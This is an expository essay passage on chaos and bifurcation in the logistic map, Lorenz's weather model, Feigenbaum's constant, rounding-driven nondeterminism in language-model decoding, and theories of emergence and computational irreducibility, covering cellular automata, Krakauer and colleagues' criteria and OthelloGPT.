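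### From one value to two, four and chaos

With r = 2.8 and a start of 0.2, the rule gives 0.448, 0.692, 0.596, 0.674, 0.615 and so on, closing in on 0.643. This is a fixed point, a value that the rule leaves unchanged. Solving x = r·x·(1 − x) puts it at 1 − 1/r. Larger values of r lead to different long-run behaviour:

| r | Long-run behaviour | Values |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | fixed point | 0.643 |
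| 3.2 | cycle of two | 0.513, 0.799 |
| 3.5 | cycle of four | 0.383, 0.827, 0.501, 0.875 |
| 4 | chaos: almost every start wanders for ever without repeating | anywhere from 0 to 1 |

The fixed point still exists at r = 3.2, at 0.6875, but nearby values no longer converge to it. The slope of the rule is r(1 − 2x), which equals 2 − r at the fixed point, so each step multiplies a small difference between x and the fixed point by about 2 − r. At r = 2.8 this factor is −0.8, so the difference changes sign and shrinks by about a fifth at each step. At r = 3.2 it is −1.2, so the difference grows until x settles into alternating between two values. The change happens at r = 3, where the factor is −1.

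A bifurcation is a qualitative change of this kind in a system's long-run behaviour when a parameter passes a critical value. The formula stays the same, the parameter changes smoothly, and the long-run values need not jump. At r = 3.0001, the two values in the cycle are less than 0.007 apart, and they separate continuously as r rises.

For r below 3, the final values follow the smooth curve 1 − 1/r and give no hint of a split. The approach to the fixed point does, because it slows as r nears 3. Close to the fixed point, each step multiplies the deviation from it by −0.8 at r = 2.8, −0.9 at 2.9 and −0.99 at 2.99. A straight line through these factors reaches −1 at exactly r = 3.

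### Why errors double at r = 4

At r = 4, starting values of 0.300 and 0.301 in the logistic map become 0.840 and 0.842 after one step. After eight steps the values are 0.45 and 0.72, and after ten they are 0.04 and 0.62.

The speed of this separation follows from some school trigonometry. Any x between 0 and 1 is sin²θ for some angle θ between 0° and 90°. The rule then gives

4·sin²θ·(1 − sin²θ) = 4·sin²θ·cos²θ = sin²(2θ)

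so each step doubles the angle, and with it any small error in the angle. (An angle beyond 90° folds back into the range, which makes this the tent map in other units.) An error of 10⁻¹⁰ of the range becomes 2ⁿ × 10⁻¹⁰ after n steps. It reaches the size of the whole range when 2ⁿ = 10¹⁰, so n = 10/log₁₀2, or about 33.

A small error in x itself doubles only on average. Each step multiplies it by |4 − 8x|, which is close to 4 near the ends of the range and close to 0 in the middle. In the example above, the gap shrank from 0.0044 to 0.0012 at the third step because both values were near 0.5. Over a long run, the geometric mean of these factors is 2. Its natural logarithm, about 0.69, is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which small errors grow per step. A positive exponent means small errors grow exponentially.

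Better measurement helps very little when errors grow this fast. Knowing the starting value ten times as precisely extends an accurate prediction by 3.3 steps, and knowing it a million times as precisely extends it by 20. A computer that works to 16 digits stops following the true path after about 50 steps.

Chaos requires more than growing errors. The linear rule x → 2x doubles every error, but it also doubles x, so the error stays the same fraction of the answer. The logistic map stretches small differences and folds the results back into the same range, and this folding requires a nonlinear rule.

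### Lorenz's rounded numbers

In 1961 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was running a weather model with 12 variables. To re-examine part of a run, he restarted the program using numbers from the middle of an earlier printout. The new run followed the old one for a while, then diverged until the two had nothing in common. *The coyote who found chaos* (2026), a blog history, recounts that he checked the punched tape and restarted the program, with the same result. The runs diverged because the computer stored about six digits and the printout showed only three, so a value such as 0.506127 was entered as 0.506. The difference between the runs doubled about every four simulated days.

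Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, looked for the effect in something much simpler, a layer of fluid warmed from below:

X′ = σ(Y − X)
Y′ = X(r − Z) − Y
Z′ = XY − bZ

The primes denote rates of change. X is the strength of the circulation, Y the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and Z the departure of the temperature from an even gradient. The products XZ and XY make the system nonlinear. The parameter r measures the heating, and changing it produces bifurcations in this system as well. The fluid stays at rest for r below 1, and above 1 it can circulate steadily. With Lorenz's values σ = 10 and b = 8/3, steady circulation becomes unstable at r = 24.74, and he set r above that, to 28.

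His computer took about a second per step. For about 1,650 steps, the circulation oscillated around a steady state in slowly growing swings. Then it began to reverse direction at irregular intervals, after one, two, three or more swings.

Lorenz found order in this by listing only the peaks of Z and plotting each peak against the next. The points fell on a single curve shaped like a tent, steeper than 45° everywhere, so a small difference between two runs had to grow from peak to peak. He idealised this curve as the tent map, in which an error ε becomes 2ᵏε after k steps. He called the evidence strong but short of proof, because it rested on a finite series of computed numbers. He also noted that a computer has finitely many states, so every computed solution must eventually repeat. In 1999 Warwick Tucker proved, with computer assistance, that the equations are chaotic.

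Lorenz concluded that no method can forecast the atmosphere's sufficiently distant future unless its present state is known exactly. He thought the limit might be a few days or a few centuries, and suggested finding it by comparing pairs of model runs that start from nearly identical conditions. Meteorologists did this with larger models, and the usual estimate for day-to-day weather is now about two weeks.

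### Forecasting with many runs

Weather centres deal with this sensitivity through ensemble forecasting. A centre cannot know the exact state of the atmosphere, so it runs its model from several dozen starting states, all compatible with the observations. If 40 of 50 runs bring rain to a town next Tuesday, the forecast is roughly an 80% chance, after corrections for the model's known biases. European and American centres began doing this routinely in 1992, which *The coyote who found chaos* puts at 31 years after the discovery.

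Ensembles also measure how predictable each day is. In the logistic map at r = 4, errors shrink whenever x passes near 0.5 and grow fastest near the ends. Some states of the atmosphere also amplify errors more than others. Forecasters can be fairly confident about a week if the runs stay close together throughout it, but they know not to trust any single run when the runs scatter after three days. This method is only as good as the model, because an error shared by all the runs doesn't appear in their spread.

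### Feigenbaum's constant

Between r = 3 and r = 4 the logistic map's cycle doubles again and again:

| Cycle that appears | Value of r | Gap since the last doubling | Previous gap ÷ this gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 values | 3.00000 | | |
| 4 values | 3.44949 | 0.44949 | |
| 8 values | 3.54409 | 0.09460 | 4.75 |
| 16 values | 3.56441 | 0.02032 | 4.66 |
| 32 values | 3.56876 | 0.00435 | 4.67 |

The gaps between doublings shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit below r ≈ 3.56995. Above that value, the behaviour is chaotic except in windows of regular cycles, such as a cycle of three values near r = 3.83.

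Mitchell Feigenbaum, a physicist at Los Alamos, worked out these values in 1975 on a programmable pocket calculator. The calculator was so slow that he tried to shorten the search by guessing where the next doubling would be, and he noticed that the gaps between doublings shrank by a nearly constant factor, about 4.669. Some weeks later he repeated the work for a different rule, x → r·sin(πx). The doublings came at other values of r, but the factor was again 4.669.

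The ratio tends to 4.6692016… for every smooth rule whose graph has a single hump with an ordinary rounded top, subject to some technical conditions. Feigenbaum explained this by showing that flipping and magnifying the graph of the rule applied twice, near the top of the hump, makes it look much like the graph of the rule applied once. Each doubling repeats the comparison at a smaller scale, and the graphs approach a common shape that doesn't depend on the original formula. In 1982 Albert Libchaber and colleagues measured a ratio of about 4.4 in a small cell of convecting mercury, a system with far more variables than the logistic map.

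The constant, 4.6692, can be used to predict where later cycles begin. The cycles of four and eight begin 0.09460 apart in r. Dividing this gap by the constant and adding the result to the value of r where the cycle of eight begins gives a prediction of r = 3.56435 for the cycle of 16. The true value is 3.56441. The same arithmetic predicts where chaos begins, although no one can predict a chaotic path for long.

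### Nonlinear does not mean unpredictable

A nonlinear system can be predictable. In the logistic map at r = 2.8, almost every starting value leads to 0.643, so an observer who mismeasures the start will still forecast the end correctly. The FPUT chain, also nonlinear, came back nearly to its starting state. Gravity weakens nonlinearly with distance, yet astronomers forecast eclipses centuries ahead. The solar system is chaotic, but errors in the planets' positions take millions of years to grow much, so the chaos hardly affects eclipse forecasts.

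In a chaotic system, a small change in the starting value eventually produces a very different path, but it often leaves long-run averages unchanged. In the logistic map at r = 4, x can be written as sin²θ, and for almost every starting value the angle θ is spread evenly over its range in the long run. As a result, x spends a third of its time below 0.25, a third between 0.25 and 0.75 and a third above 0.75, with an average of 0.5. One exception is a start at exactly 0.75, which is a fixed point that repels nearby values. Two runs with completely different values at step 1,000 will therefore almost always have the same long-run shares. Climate models rely on a similar regularity. They can't predict the weather in Oslo on a particular day in 2050, but they can estimate what a typical January will be like.

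If a system has two separate kinds of long-run behaviour, its long-run average depends on which one the starting point leads to. A small change in the parameter r can also change the average by moving the logistic map from chaos into one of its regular windows.

### Rounding errors in language models

A language model feeds its own output back as input, so tiny differences may grow there too. The cleanest test is greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the most probable token. With no random draws, the output should be repeatable, but the same prompt often produces different text from one run to the next.

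The differences start with rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of the additions, as in float32. Many models run in bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 add up to 1.0078 in this format if the two small numbers are added first, but to 1 if each is added to the 1 separately.

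Numerical variation in a language model's output comes mostly from batching. A server handles several users' requests together, and its software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that the calculation can be deterministic for a given batch and still depend on which batch a request lands in. People commonly blamed the parallel parts of a graphics processor (GPU) for finishing in an unpredictable order, but in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a GPU repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times and gave exactly the same bits every time. A forum summary, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that the lab sent one prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different completions, but only one when the software always added in the same order. According to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes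 AI Unpredictable*, the 80 completions were identical for their first 102 tokens.

Several experiments measured how often the text changes and how much the changes matter. Yuan and colleagues ran four models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), Du, Khan and colleagues kept the hardware fixed and compared bfloat16 with FP16, another 16-bit format. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) ran a small model on two kinds of GPU. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) sent each of 70 prompts five times while the server was also handling other requests.

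| Experiment | Texts that differed | Effect on results |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, 500 mathematics problems, bfloat16 | over 90% | accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 1.0 points |
| Du and colleagues, programming tasks, 3-billion-parameter model | 74% | 2.4% of programs changed between passing and failing |
| *What Does a Harness Repair?* | about 58% of calls | accuracy differed by at most 1 point |
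| *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* | 58 of 70 prompts | the assigned label varied on 5 of 70 |

As in the logistic map, the paths differ far more than the averages, but there are exceptions. On a set of grade-school math problems, the model in the second row switched between right and wrong on 19% of prompts when the format changed.

Yuan and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. In their most quoted result, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. The length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit arithmetic both figures were zero. The share of heads in 30 coin tosses also has a standard deviation of about 9 points, so in effect each set-up drew a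 fresh sample of answers. When the model gave 64 randomly sampled answers to each problem, average accuracy varied by only 0.37 points across six set-ups.

A difference in software can also shift the average score. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) ran one 8-billion-parameter model with greedy decoding in six serving programs. On grade-school mathematics, the model scored between 83.6% and 84.8% in five of them and 73.3% in the sixth. A gap that large, which more runs would not average away, points to a systematic difference in how the sixth program runs the model more than to rounding errors that happened to grow.

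### Whether this is chaos

In the logistic map at r = 4, a tiny difference doubles on average at each step, so it takes many steps to become large. In greedy decoding, texts mostly diverge in a single step, when the final comparison of token scores turns a negligible difference into a different word. From there, the model is continuing two different texts. Du and colleagues compared the scores of the two leading tokens at the step where texts first diverged. The median gap was about 0.00001, and in 30 of 59 cases the scores were exactly tied in bfloat16. Where texts agreed, the median gap at comparable steps was 5.9. Rounding errors from the earlier layers were about the same size in both groups.

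An intervention by Du and colleagues supported this account. They recalculated the last matrix multiplication in 32-bit arithmetic only when the two highest scores were nearly tied, which happened at about 1% of steps. This raised exact agreement between the formats by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of GPU. The benefit disappeared with batches of eight or more, where errors from earlier layers dominated.

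Differences can also grow inside a single pass through the network. Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Error Analysis of Large Language Models*, proved a worst-case bound on rounding error that grows exponentially with the number of layers. They then simulated small transformers with random weights. The mean error grew roughly exponentially, but the median was orders of magnitude smaller, so a few large errors accounted for most of the mean. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, made tiny changes to the inputs of two trained models. Rounding erased most of these changes, but a few caused sudden jumps in the output. The paper reports sensitivities in the millions because it divides a small jump in output by a far smaller change in input. The largest change in the model's output vector was about 0.015.

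*Chaos in reason* (2026) reports positive Lyapunov exponents and other signs of chaos in the internal states of models that reason step by step. Such measurements are hard to interpret for ordinary text. Once two runs produce different tokens, their later inputs differ, and that alone would make their internal states separate.

The clearest case of chaos comes from a language model modified by Jones (2026) in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*. Instead of choosing one token, the program averaged the vectors of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and fed the average back as the next input after a fixed prompt. Jones varied the temperature, which controls how evenly the probabilities are spread, and the strength of a fixed vector added inside the network. Depending on these settings, the loop repeated a phrase such as "The existence" forever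 or wandered chaotically. In a half-billion-parameter model it also went through period doublings, and the last ratio Jones measured was within 0.008% of Feigenbaum's constant.

Jones then changed only the batch layout, using 64-bit arithmetic. The leading tokens eventually differed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but in only 7 of 192 periodic ones. A periodic loop shrinks rounding errors, as the logistic map does at r = 2.8. The study is a single-author preprint, and its loop differs from ordinary generation, where the text keeps getting longer. Jones also tested ordinary greedy decoding on 256 mathematics problems in a 7-billion-parameter model, and halving the batch size changed 2.3% of the answers.

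Unlike meteorologists, engineers can restore the exact starting state and repeat every step. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report, describes software whose results don't depend on the batch, with a slowdown that its developers call negligible. Other batch-independent software took 18% longer in the medical-document tests and more than twice as long in *BlockLock* (2026). *BlockLock*'s own method keeps the shape of the batch fixed instead, which adds 5% to 7% to the running time. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) points out that even with batch-independent software, splitting a model across a different number of GPUs can still change its output.

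A repeatable system can still be sensitive to small changes in its input. The logistic map at r = 4 is chaotic, even though it gives the same numbers every time it runs on the same machine from the same starting value. Likewise, a repeatable language model may write something quite different when a user adds a comma to the prompt.

Uncertainty about which abilities a model will have is a separate problem. An ability is a success rate over many tasks, which can stay almost the same while most of the individual outputs change. Conversely, a developer could make every output exactly repeatable and still not know, before training a larger model, whether it will be able to multiply four-digit numbers. Predicting what a larger model will do is more like predicting what the logistic map does at an untried value of r. Knowing x to more decimal places at r = 2.8 would not help with that prediction,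 but measuring how quickly x approaches the fixed point would.

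## What emergence means, and what only simulation can reveal

A language model's success rate is a large-scale fact about a system whose small-scale rules are simple and fully known. Physicists and philosophers call many such facts emergent, but they use the word in several senses, and a fact can be emergent in one sense but not another.

### More is different

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that the same fundamental laws govern all ordinary matter, including brains. He disagreed with colleagues who concluded that someone who knows these laws could use them to reconstruct the rest of science. He argued that large collections of particles have properties that nobody would find by extrapolating from a few particles, and that each level of complexity needs new concepts.

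His simplest example was the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with one nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. Quantum mechanics favours neither direction, and the molecule turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second, so on average it points neither way. Hydrogen phosphide, a similar pyramid twice as heavy, inverts a tenth as often. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never inverts. It stays left-handed or right-handed even though the laws favour neither form, which physicists call a broken symmetry. The same laws hold for all three molecules, but a chemist describing sugar has to include its handedness and can ignore inversion.

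Anderson thought that scientists could often explain a large system by its parts, but that predicting it from them was nearly hopeless. Once physicists had every fundamental law they needed, they still took 30 years to explain superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some cold materials.

### Strong and weak emergence

In *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), the philosopher David Chalmers calls a large-scale phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the small scale. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case, though many other philosophers dispute this. A computer program's output is never strongly emergent relative to the program, because anyone with the program and its inputs can deduce the output by carrying out the steps.

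Chalmers calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the small-scale rules, so emergence depends on the observer. The return of energy in the FPUT chain was emergent for Fermi, but perhaps not for a physicist who has studied solitons. Chalmers accepts this, and in notes from 1990 he called emergence a psychological property. He rejected a broader definition, under which a property is emergent whenever the whole has it and no part does, because it would include filing cabinets and XOR gates.

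In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau tried to define the weak kind without mentioning anyone's expectations. He starts with a system made of small parts and a rule for how the parts change. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule and the outside conditions (such as the starting state), but only by simulation. A simulation applies the rule over and over until the state appears or fails to appear. On this definition, even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to go through the steps.

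*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection by Wilson (2013) that Bedau's definition still describes only what people can know, not a feature of the world. Bedau's reply is in the definition itself, which concerns what derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. But this makes weak emergence hard to establish, because failing to find a shortcut doesn't prove that there isn't one.

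### Fluids

Many physicists treat emergence as successful coarse-graining, which means replacing many detailed variables with a few summary variables that still predict the system. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) uses fluids as an example. A glass of water contains nearly 10²⁵ molecules, each with its own position and velocity, but an engineer calculating the flow through a pipe needs only bulk quantities such as pressure, density and viscosity. Given these, molecular details add almost nothing to the forecast, so Krakauer and colleagues say that the bulk variables "screen off" the details.

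Emergence can be gradual. In a box of gas whose molecules move independently, the share of molecules in the left half is 50% on average. The standard deviation of that share is 5 percentage points with 100 molecules and 0.05 points with a million, and it continues to shrink as the inverse square root of the number of molecules. "The gas is evenly spread" therefore becomes a more accurate description as molecules are added, with no threshold at which it becomes true.

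Emergent behaviour need not be unexpected. Leonhard Euler published equations for fluid flow in 1757, long before physicists agreed that molecules existed, so the large-scale behaviour of fluids was familiar before anyone derived it from the small scale. The freezing of hard spheres was sudden and controversial, but it is emergent in the same sense as the steady flow of water, because a few variables are enough to describe the result.

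A system can be predictable as a whole even when its parts behave chaotically. *Prediction* (2010) points out that the path of each molecule in the air of an office becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the room's temperature remains predictable.

### The Game of Life

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It uses an unlimited grid of square cells. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. At every step, a dead cell becomes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. A living cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. A computer can run the game using only addition and comparison.

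A horizontal row of three living cells shows how the rule works. The middle cell has two living neighbours and survives, while each end cell has one and dies. The cells just above and below the middle each have three living neighbours and come alive. The row becomes a column, which becomes a row again at the next step. A glider, a pattern of five living cells, returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal, although the rule contains nothing about movement.

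These patterns have short cycles, so predicting them doesn't take a long simulation. The R pentomino also has five living cells, but it spreads irregularly, throwing off gliders and other debris. It settles into a stable state after 1,103 steps rather than growing for ever, but as far as anyone knows, the only way to find this out is to run it. Bedau therefore counts its limited growth as weakly emergent.

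This example shows a problem with the phrase "only by simulation". Now that someone has run the R pentomino, a program can give the answer by printing "1,103". Such a program exists for any single starting pattern, so the claim that there is no shortcut makes sense only for a whole family of questions, such as what eventually happens to each possible starting pattern.

Bedau also shows that weakly emergent states can obey simple statistical laws. Running many random starting patterns shows how often a glider appears within the first hundred steps, and that frequency predicts how often gliders will appear in new random patterns. But it generally takes a simulation to show whether a particular pattern produces one.

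### Rule 110 and computational irreducibility

Simpler automata than Life exist. In an elementary cellular automaton, the cells form a single row and each is 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its left and right neighbours, which gives eight cases and therefore 256 possible rules. In Rule 110, if the left neighbour, the cell and the right neighbour are p, q and r, the new value is

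q + r − qr − pqr

In Rule 110, a cell becomes 1 if it or its right neighbour is 1, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all 1. Starting from a single 1, with zeros beyond both ends, the first five rows are 00001, 00011, 00111, 01101 and 11111. Over longer runs, the rule produces localised patterns that move across a regular background and collide.

Matthew Cook published a proof in 2004 that Rule 110 is universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation a computer can. In his construction, moving patterns carry data and their collisions process it. The Game of Life is universal too. Conway used streams of gliders as signals and made logic gates by combining guns, which emit gliders, with eaters, which destroy them.

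Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who numbered these rules, calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its later states drastically faster than running it step by step. Some complicated-looking rules are reducible. In Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. This operation, XOR, is addition in which 1 + 1 counts as 0, so the effects of different starting cells can be added separately, and most of them cancel. A cell's value after a million steps depends on only 128 of the starting cells, whose positions follow from the binary form of one million. Nobody has found such a formula for Rule 110.

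Chaos is also different from irreducibility. The logistic map at r = 4 depends sensitively on its starting value, but a starting value of sin²θ becomes sin²(2ⁿθ) after n steps, so one formula gives the result without computing the steps in between. Only imprecise knowledge of the starting value limits the forecast.

### Questions about "ever"

No program can answer every question about how a universal system will behave, however fast the computer. Suppose a program H could always tell whether a given program, run on a given input, eventually stops. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own text. If it does, D runs for ever, and if it doesn't, D stops. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is impossible, so H can't exist. Alan Turing proved this in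 1936. Computer scientists call a question undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case.

The result also applies to Life. For any program, someone could build a Life pattern that runs it and settles down only if the program stops. A method that could tell whether any given Life pattern eventually settles down would therefore do the same thing as H, and Bedau notes that no such method exists.

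This undecidability rules out a general method for all patterns, but particular cases can still be settled, as the R pentomino shows. It also depends on unlimited space. A finite board has a finite number of arrangements, so every run must eventually repeat, and an observer could in principle follow it until it does. Even on an infinite grid, questions about a fixed number of steps are decidable. For example, running 1,000 steps shows whether a cell is alive at step 1,000.

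Undecidability and irreducibility are different claims. Universality proves that some questions about what Rule 110 will ever do are undecidable, but not that a million-step forecast must take a million steps. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods came closer to proving the second claim in 2006, when they showed that forecasting Rule 110 is "P-complete". This means that if many processors working at once could drastically shorten the forecast, they could do the same for every problem that an ordinary computer solves efficiently. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible.

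### From irreducible to unpredictable

Some people conclude from all this that complex systems are beyond prediction. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many complex systems in nature are computationally irreducible.
2. Nobody can find the future state of an irreducible system without running it or doing a calculation of similar length.
3. To predict a system is to find its future state in full detail.
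4. Therefore nobody can predict these systems in advance.

Wolfram based the first premise mainly on numerical experiments. It may be true, but there is little proof. Cook's proof depends on carefully prepared starting rows, and it doesn't show that typical rows are hard to forecast.

The second premise is close to a definition, but the conclusion follows from it only if we also assume that the computer runs no faster than nature. With a fast computer and a good model, a weather centre can simulate ten days of weather in hours, so it can make a forecast without a shortcut.

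Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld dispute the third premise in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. They point out that physicists usually want only coarse or statistical information. To see whether coarse information can be predictable when the details are not, they tried to coarse-grain all 256 elementary automata.

They divide the row into blocks of N cells and replace each block with one summary cell. A summary works if two procedures give exactly the same result for every starting row. The first procedure runs the original rule for N steps and then summarises the row. The second summarises the starting row and then runs a new, coarser rule for one step.

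Rule 184, a simple model of traffic, provides an example of a useful summary. Each 1 is a car, which moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. If the cells are grouped into blocks of two, the program can keep the number of cars in each block and discard which cell a single car is in. The coarser rule then has three states (zero, one or two cars), which correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and a jam.

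Rule 146 is a more striking case, because its patterns look random. A cell becomes 1 only if it and its neighbours read 001, 100 or 111. Three adjacent 1s can arise only from five adjacent 1s one step earlier, seven two steps earlier and nine three steps earlier. If the summary divides the cells into blocks of three and records only whether each block is all 1s, then a block is all 1s after three steps if and only if it and both neighbouring blocks were all 1s at the start. This coarse rule is Rule 128, whose future is easy to predict. The forecast leaves out nearly everything that makes Rule 146 look random, but it is always correct about which blocks are all 1s.

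Israeli and Goldenfeld found at least one way to coarse-grain 240 of the 256 rules. They suspect they failed on the other 16 only because larger blocks take too much computing power.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a predictable summary for Rule 110, one of the 240, but it contains very little information. The sequence 01010 can't arise under Rule 110, so it can appear only in the starting row. If the summary records whether a block of five cells is 01010, the answer is always "no" after the first step. Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call this trivial, and nobody could use it to forecast which moving patterns will collide. *Prediction* overstates the result when it describes Rule 110 as relatively simple and predictable from the right coarse-grained perspective.

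Israeli and Goldenfeld found a better example in a universal 14-state automaton whose designers had left part of its rule unspecified. They filled the gaps by leaving the cell unchanged, and could then summarise the automaton by a four-state rule in which nothing ever changes. The summary correctly tracks three kinds of lasting structure and ignores everything that happens around them.

An earlier paper, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, also constructs an irreducible system with a non-trivial predictable part. Each cell has a letter that follows Rule 110 and a digit that follows Rule 128, so anyone can forecast the digits and ignore the letters. This proves that such systems exist, though only by joining two systems that never interact.

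The third premise is therefore false as a general claim, because an irreducible system can have predictable summaries. But the summary someone cares about may not be one of them.

### A fixed number of steps per token

The argument from irreducibility applies to a language model both when the model is used to forecast something else and when its own behaviour is being forecast.

A transformer does a fixed number of successive operations before each token, however hard the question is. Suppose a model with 80 layers is given a starting row for Rule 110, and its next token must be the value of one cell after a million steps. To simulate every step, the model would have to compute 12,500 steps per layer. Unless it has a shortcut, it will have to guess. It can simulate more steps by writing out intermediate rows, because each token it writes becomes input for the next. If the starting row has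 a single 1, writing out a thousand steps would take about half a million tokens at one token per cell, and a million steps would take about half a trillion. A model with access to a computer would do better to write a short program and run it.

The fixed number of steps makes it easier to forecast what a language model will write. If the answer has a maximum length, anyone with the model's parameters can find out by running it, and the run will end. Undecidability could arise only for a model with unlimited running time and memory. Running the model may be the fastest way to learn its answer to a given prompt, but this takes seconds.

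Questions about all possible prompts are harder. With a list of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens. Whether any of them would make a model reveal a password is decidable, since there are finitely many, but nobody could try them all. Finding out what a larger model will be able to do is difficult for another reason, which is that the relevant run is the training run, and that may take months. Developers can already use a scaling law to forecast one summary of that run, the final loss, without carrying it out. So even if the details of the run are irreducible, that doesn't settle whether the model's abilities can be forecast too.

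### A stricter test for language models

Krakauer and colleagues apply the coarse-graining view to language models. Researchers in that field often call an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and the usual evidence is a sudden rise in a score. Krakauer and colleagues want to reserve the word for cases in which a network succeeds at a task because it has formed new summary variables inside itself. They give five conditions, at least some of which typically hold when scientists speak of emergence:

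1. **Scaling.** Adding more parts of the same general kind produces a new organisation that has a short description.
2. **Criticality.** The system changes rapidly or discontinuously at some value of a control variable, and the new state calls for a new description.
3. **Compression.** The system itself uses compressed internal representations to work more accurately or efficiently.
4. **Novel bases.** The system finds a small "alphabet" of elements from which it can build its representations of many cases.
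5. **Generalisation.** Abilities that arose from one task help with different tasks.

A sudden change satisfies the second condition only if a new description comes with it. Krakauer and colleagues reject "double descent" as evidence of emergence for a similar reason. In double descent, a network's error on new data falls as the network grows, then rises, then falls again. Ordinary linear regression can show the same apparent change of regime.

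They also distinguish two kinds of system. In a "knowledge-out" system, many similar parts follow simple rules and produce something complex. Quartz, for example, produces a voltage under pressure, although nobody designed its atoms to do so. In a "knowledge-in" system, such as a brain, an economy or a language model, the complexity comes largely from outside, because evolution or learning adjusts the parts individually to fit a complex environment. Chalmers denied that a COBOL program's behaviour is emergent for a similar reason, which was that the programmer had put the complexity into the arrangement of the parts.

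Knowledge-in systems can still show emergence. Birds in a flock keep their distance, match their neighbours' direction and stay close to the group, and the flock as a whole avoids obstacles. For flocks, biologists can name both the local mechanism and the large-scale behaviour. Krakauer and colleagues want researchers to identify both in language models too, because behaviour alone can't show whether a model has a new internal organisation or an enormous stock of separately learned responses. They also write that people would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it, which is not entirely consistent with their own examples of emergence, since some are abilities that evolution or learning produced. Their demand for evidence of internal summaries doesn't depend on that remark.

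This is why Krakauer and colleagues think a jump in accuracy isn't enough to show emergence. Their example is three-digit addition, on which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. The jump might disappear if the answers were scored differently. Even if it is real, it might mean only that the model has gained the last component it needed. A program that lacks its final loop fails every test, and adding the loop raises its score from 0% to 100%, though nothing else in the program has changed. Krakauer and colleagues give more weight to a few studies that found a network's internal structure changing at the same time as its performance.

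They also reject the comparison between scale and temperature. Graphs of a model's abilities against scale can look like graphs of a phase transition, but temperature is a single quantity, while "scale" stands for billions of interdependent parameters, a vast body of text, or both. However, temperature also summarises an enormous number of variables, the velocities of the molecules. Scale is a less reliable summary. Two samples of pure water at the same temperature and pressure behave alike, whatever their individual molecules are doing, but two language models with the same number of parameters and the same compute can have quite different abilities if one trained on computer code and the other on novels. Scale could act like temperature only in a series of models whose data and training method vary in a fixed way, and any threshold would then apply only to that series.

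Krakauer and colleagues separate emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which they call doing "more with less". A calculator has many capabilities but cannot adapt one method into another by analogy. A person who understands the inverse square law for gravity can use the same idea for light and sound. They consider emergent intelligence in language models unproven. High scores can't settle this, because their standard includes how efficiently a system solves problems as well as how many it solves. Part of their evidence is an Anthropic study in which researchers needed an enormous causal graph to describe a model's mechanisms. But the graph's size might reflect the researchers' tools as much as the model.

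### A board inside OthelloGPT

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, OthelloGPT, on lists of moves from legal games. They never gave it a picture of the board or the rules, but the moves it predicted were almost always legal. It might have learned to keep track of the board or just learned a great many patterns in lists of moves.

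Li's group trained a second small network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from OthelloGPT's internal vectors, and the probe was usually right. A probe can find information that the main network never uses, so the group also altered the vectors to represent a board with a disc changed. OthelloGPT's predictions then mostly switched to moves that were legal on the altered board. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a simpler, linear probe works if it classifies discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, instead of by colour. This way of describing the board resembles the novel bases on Krakauer and colleagues' list.

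Krakauer and colleagues regard OthelloGPT as a possible case of emergence through compression, but they have two doubts. They say there is only weak evidence that the internal board causes the predictions, which seems too harsh given the experiments with altered vectors. They also cite a study that describes the internal model as a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that each cover a few squares in particular situations. Such a collection could produce a correct board without being compact.

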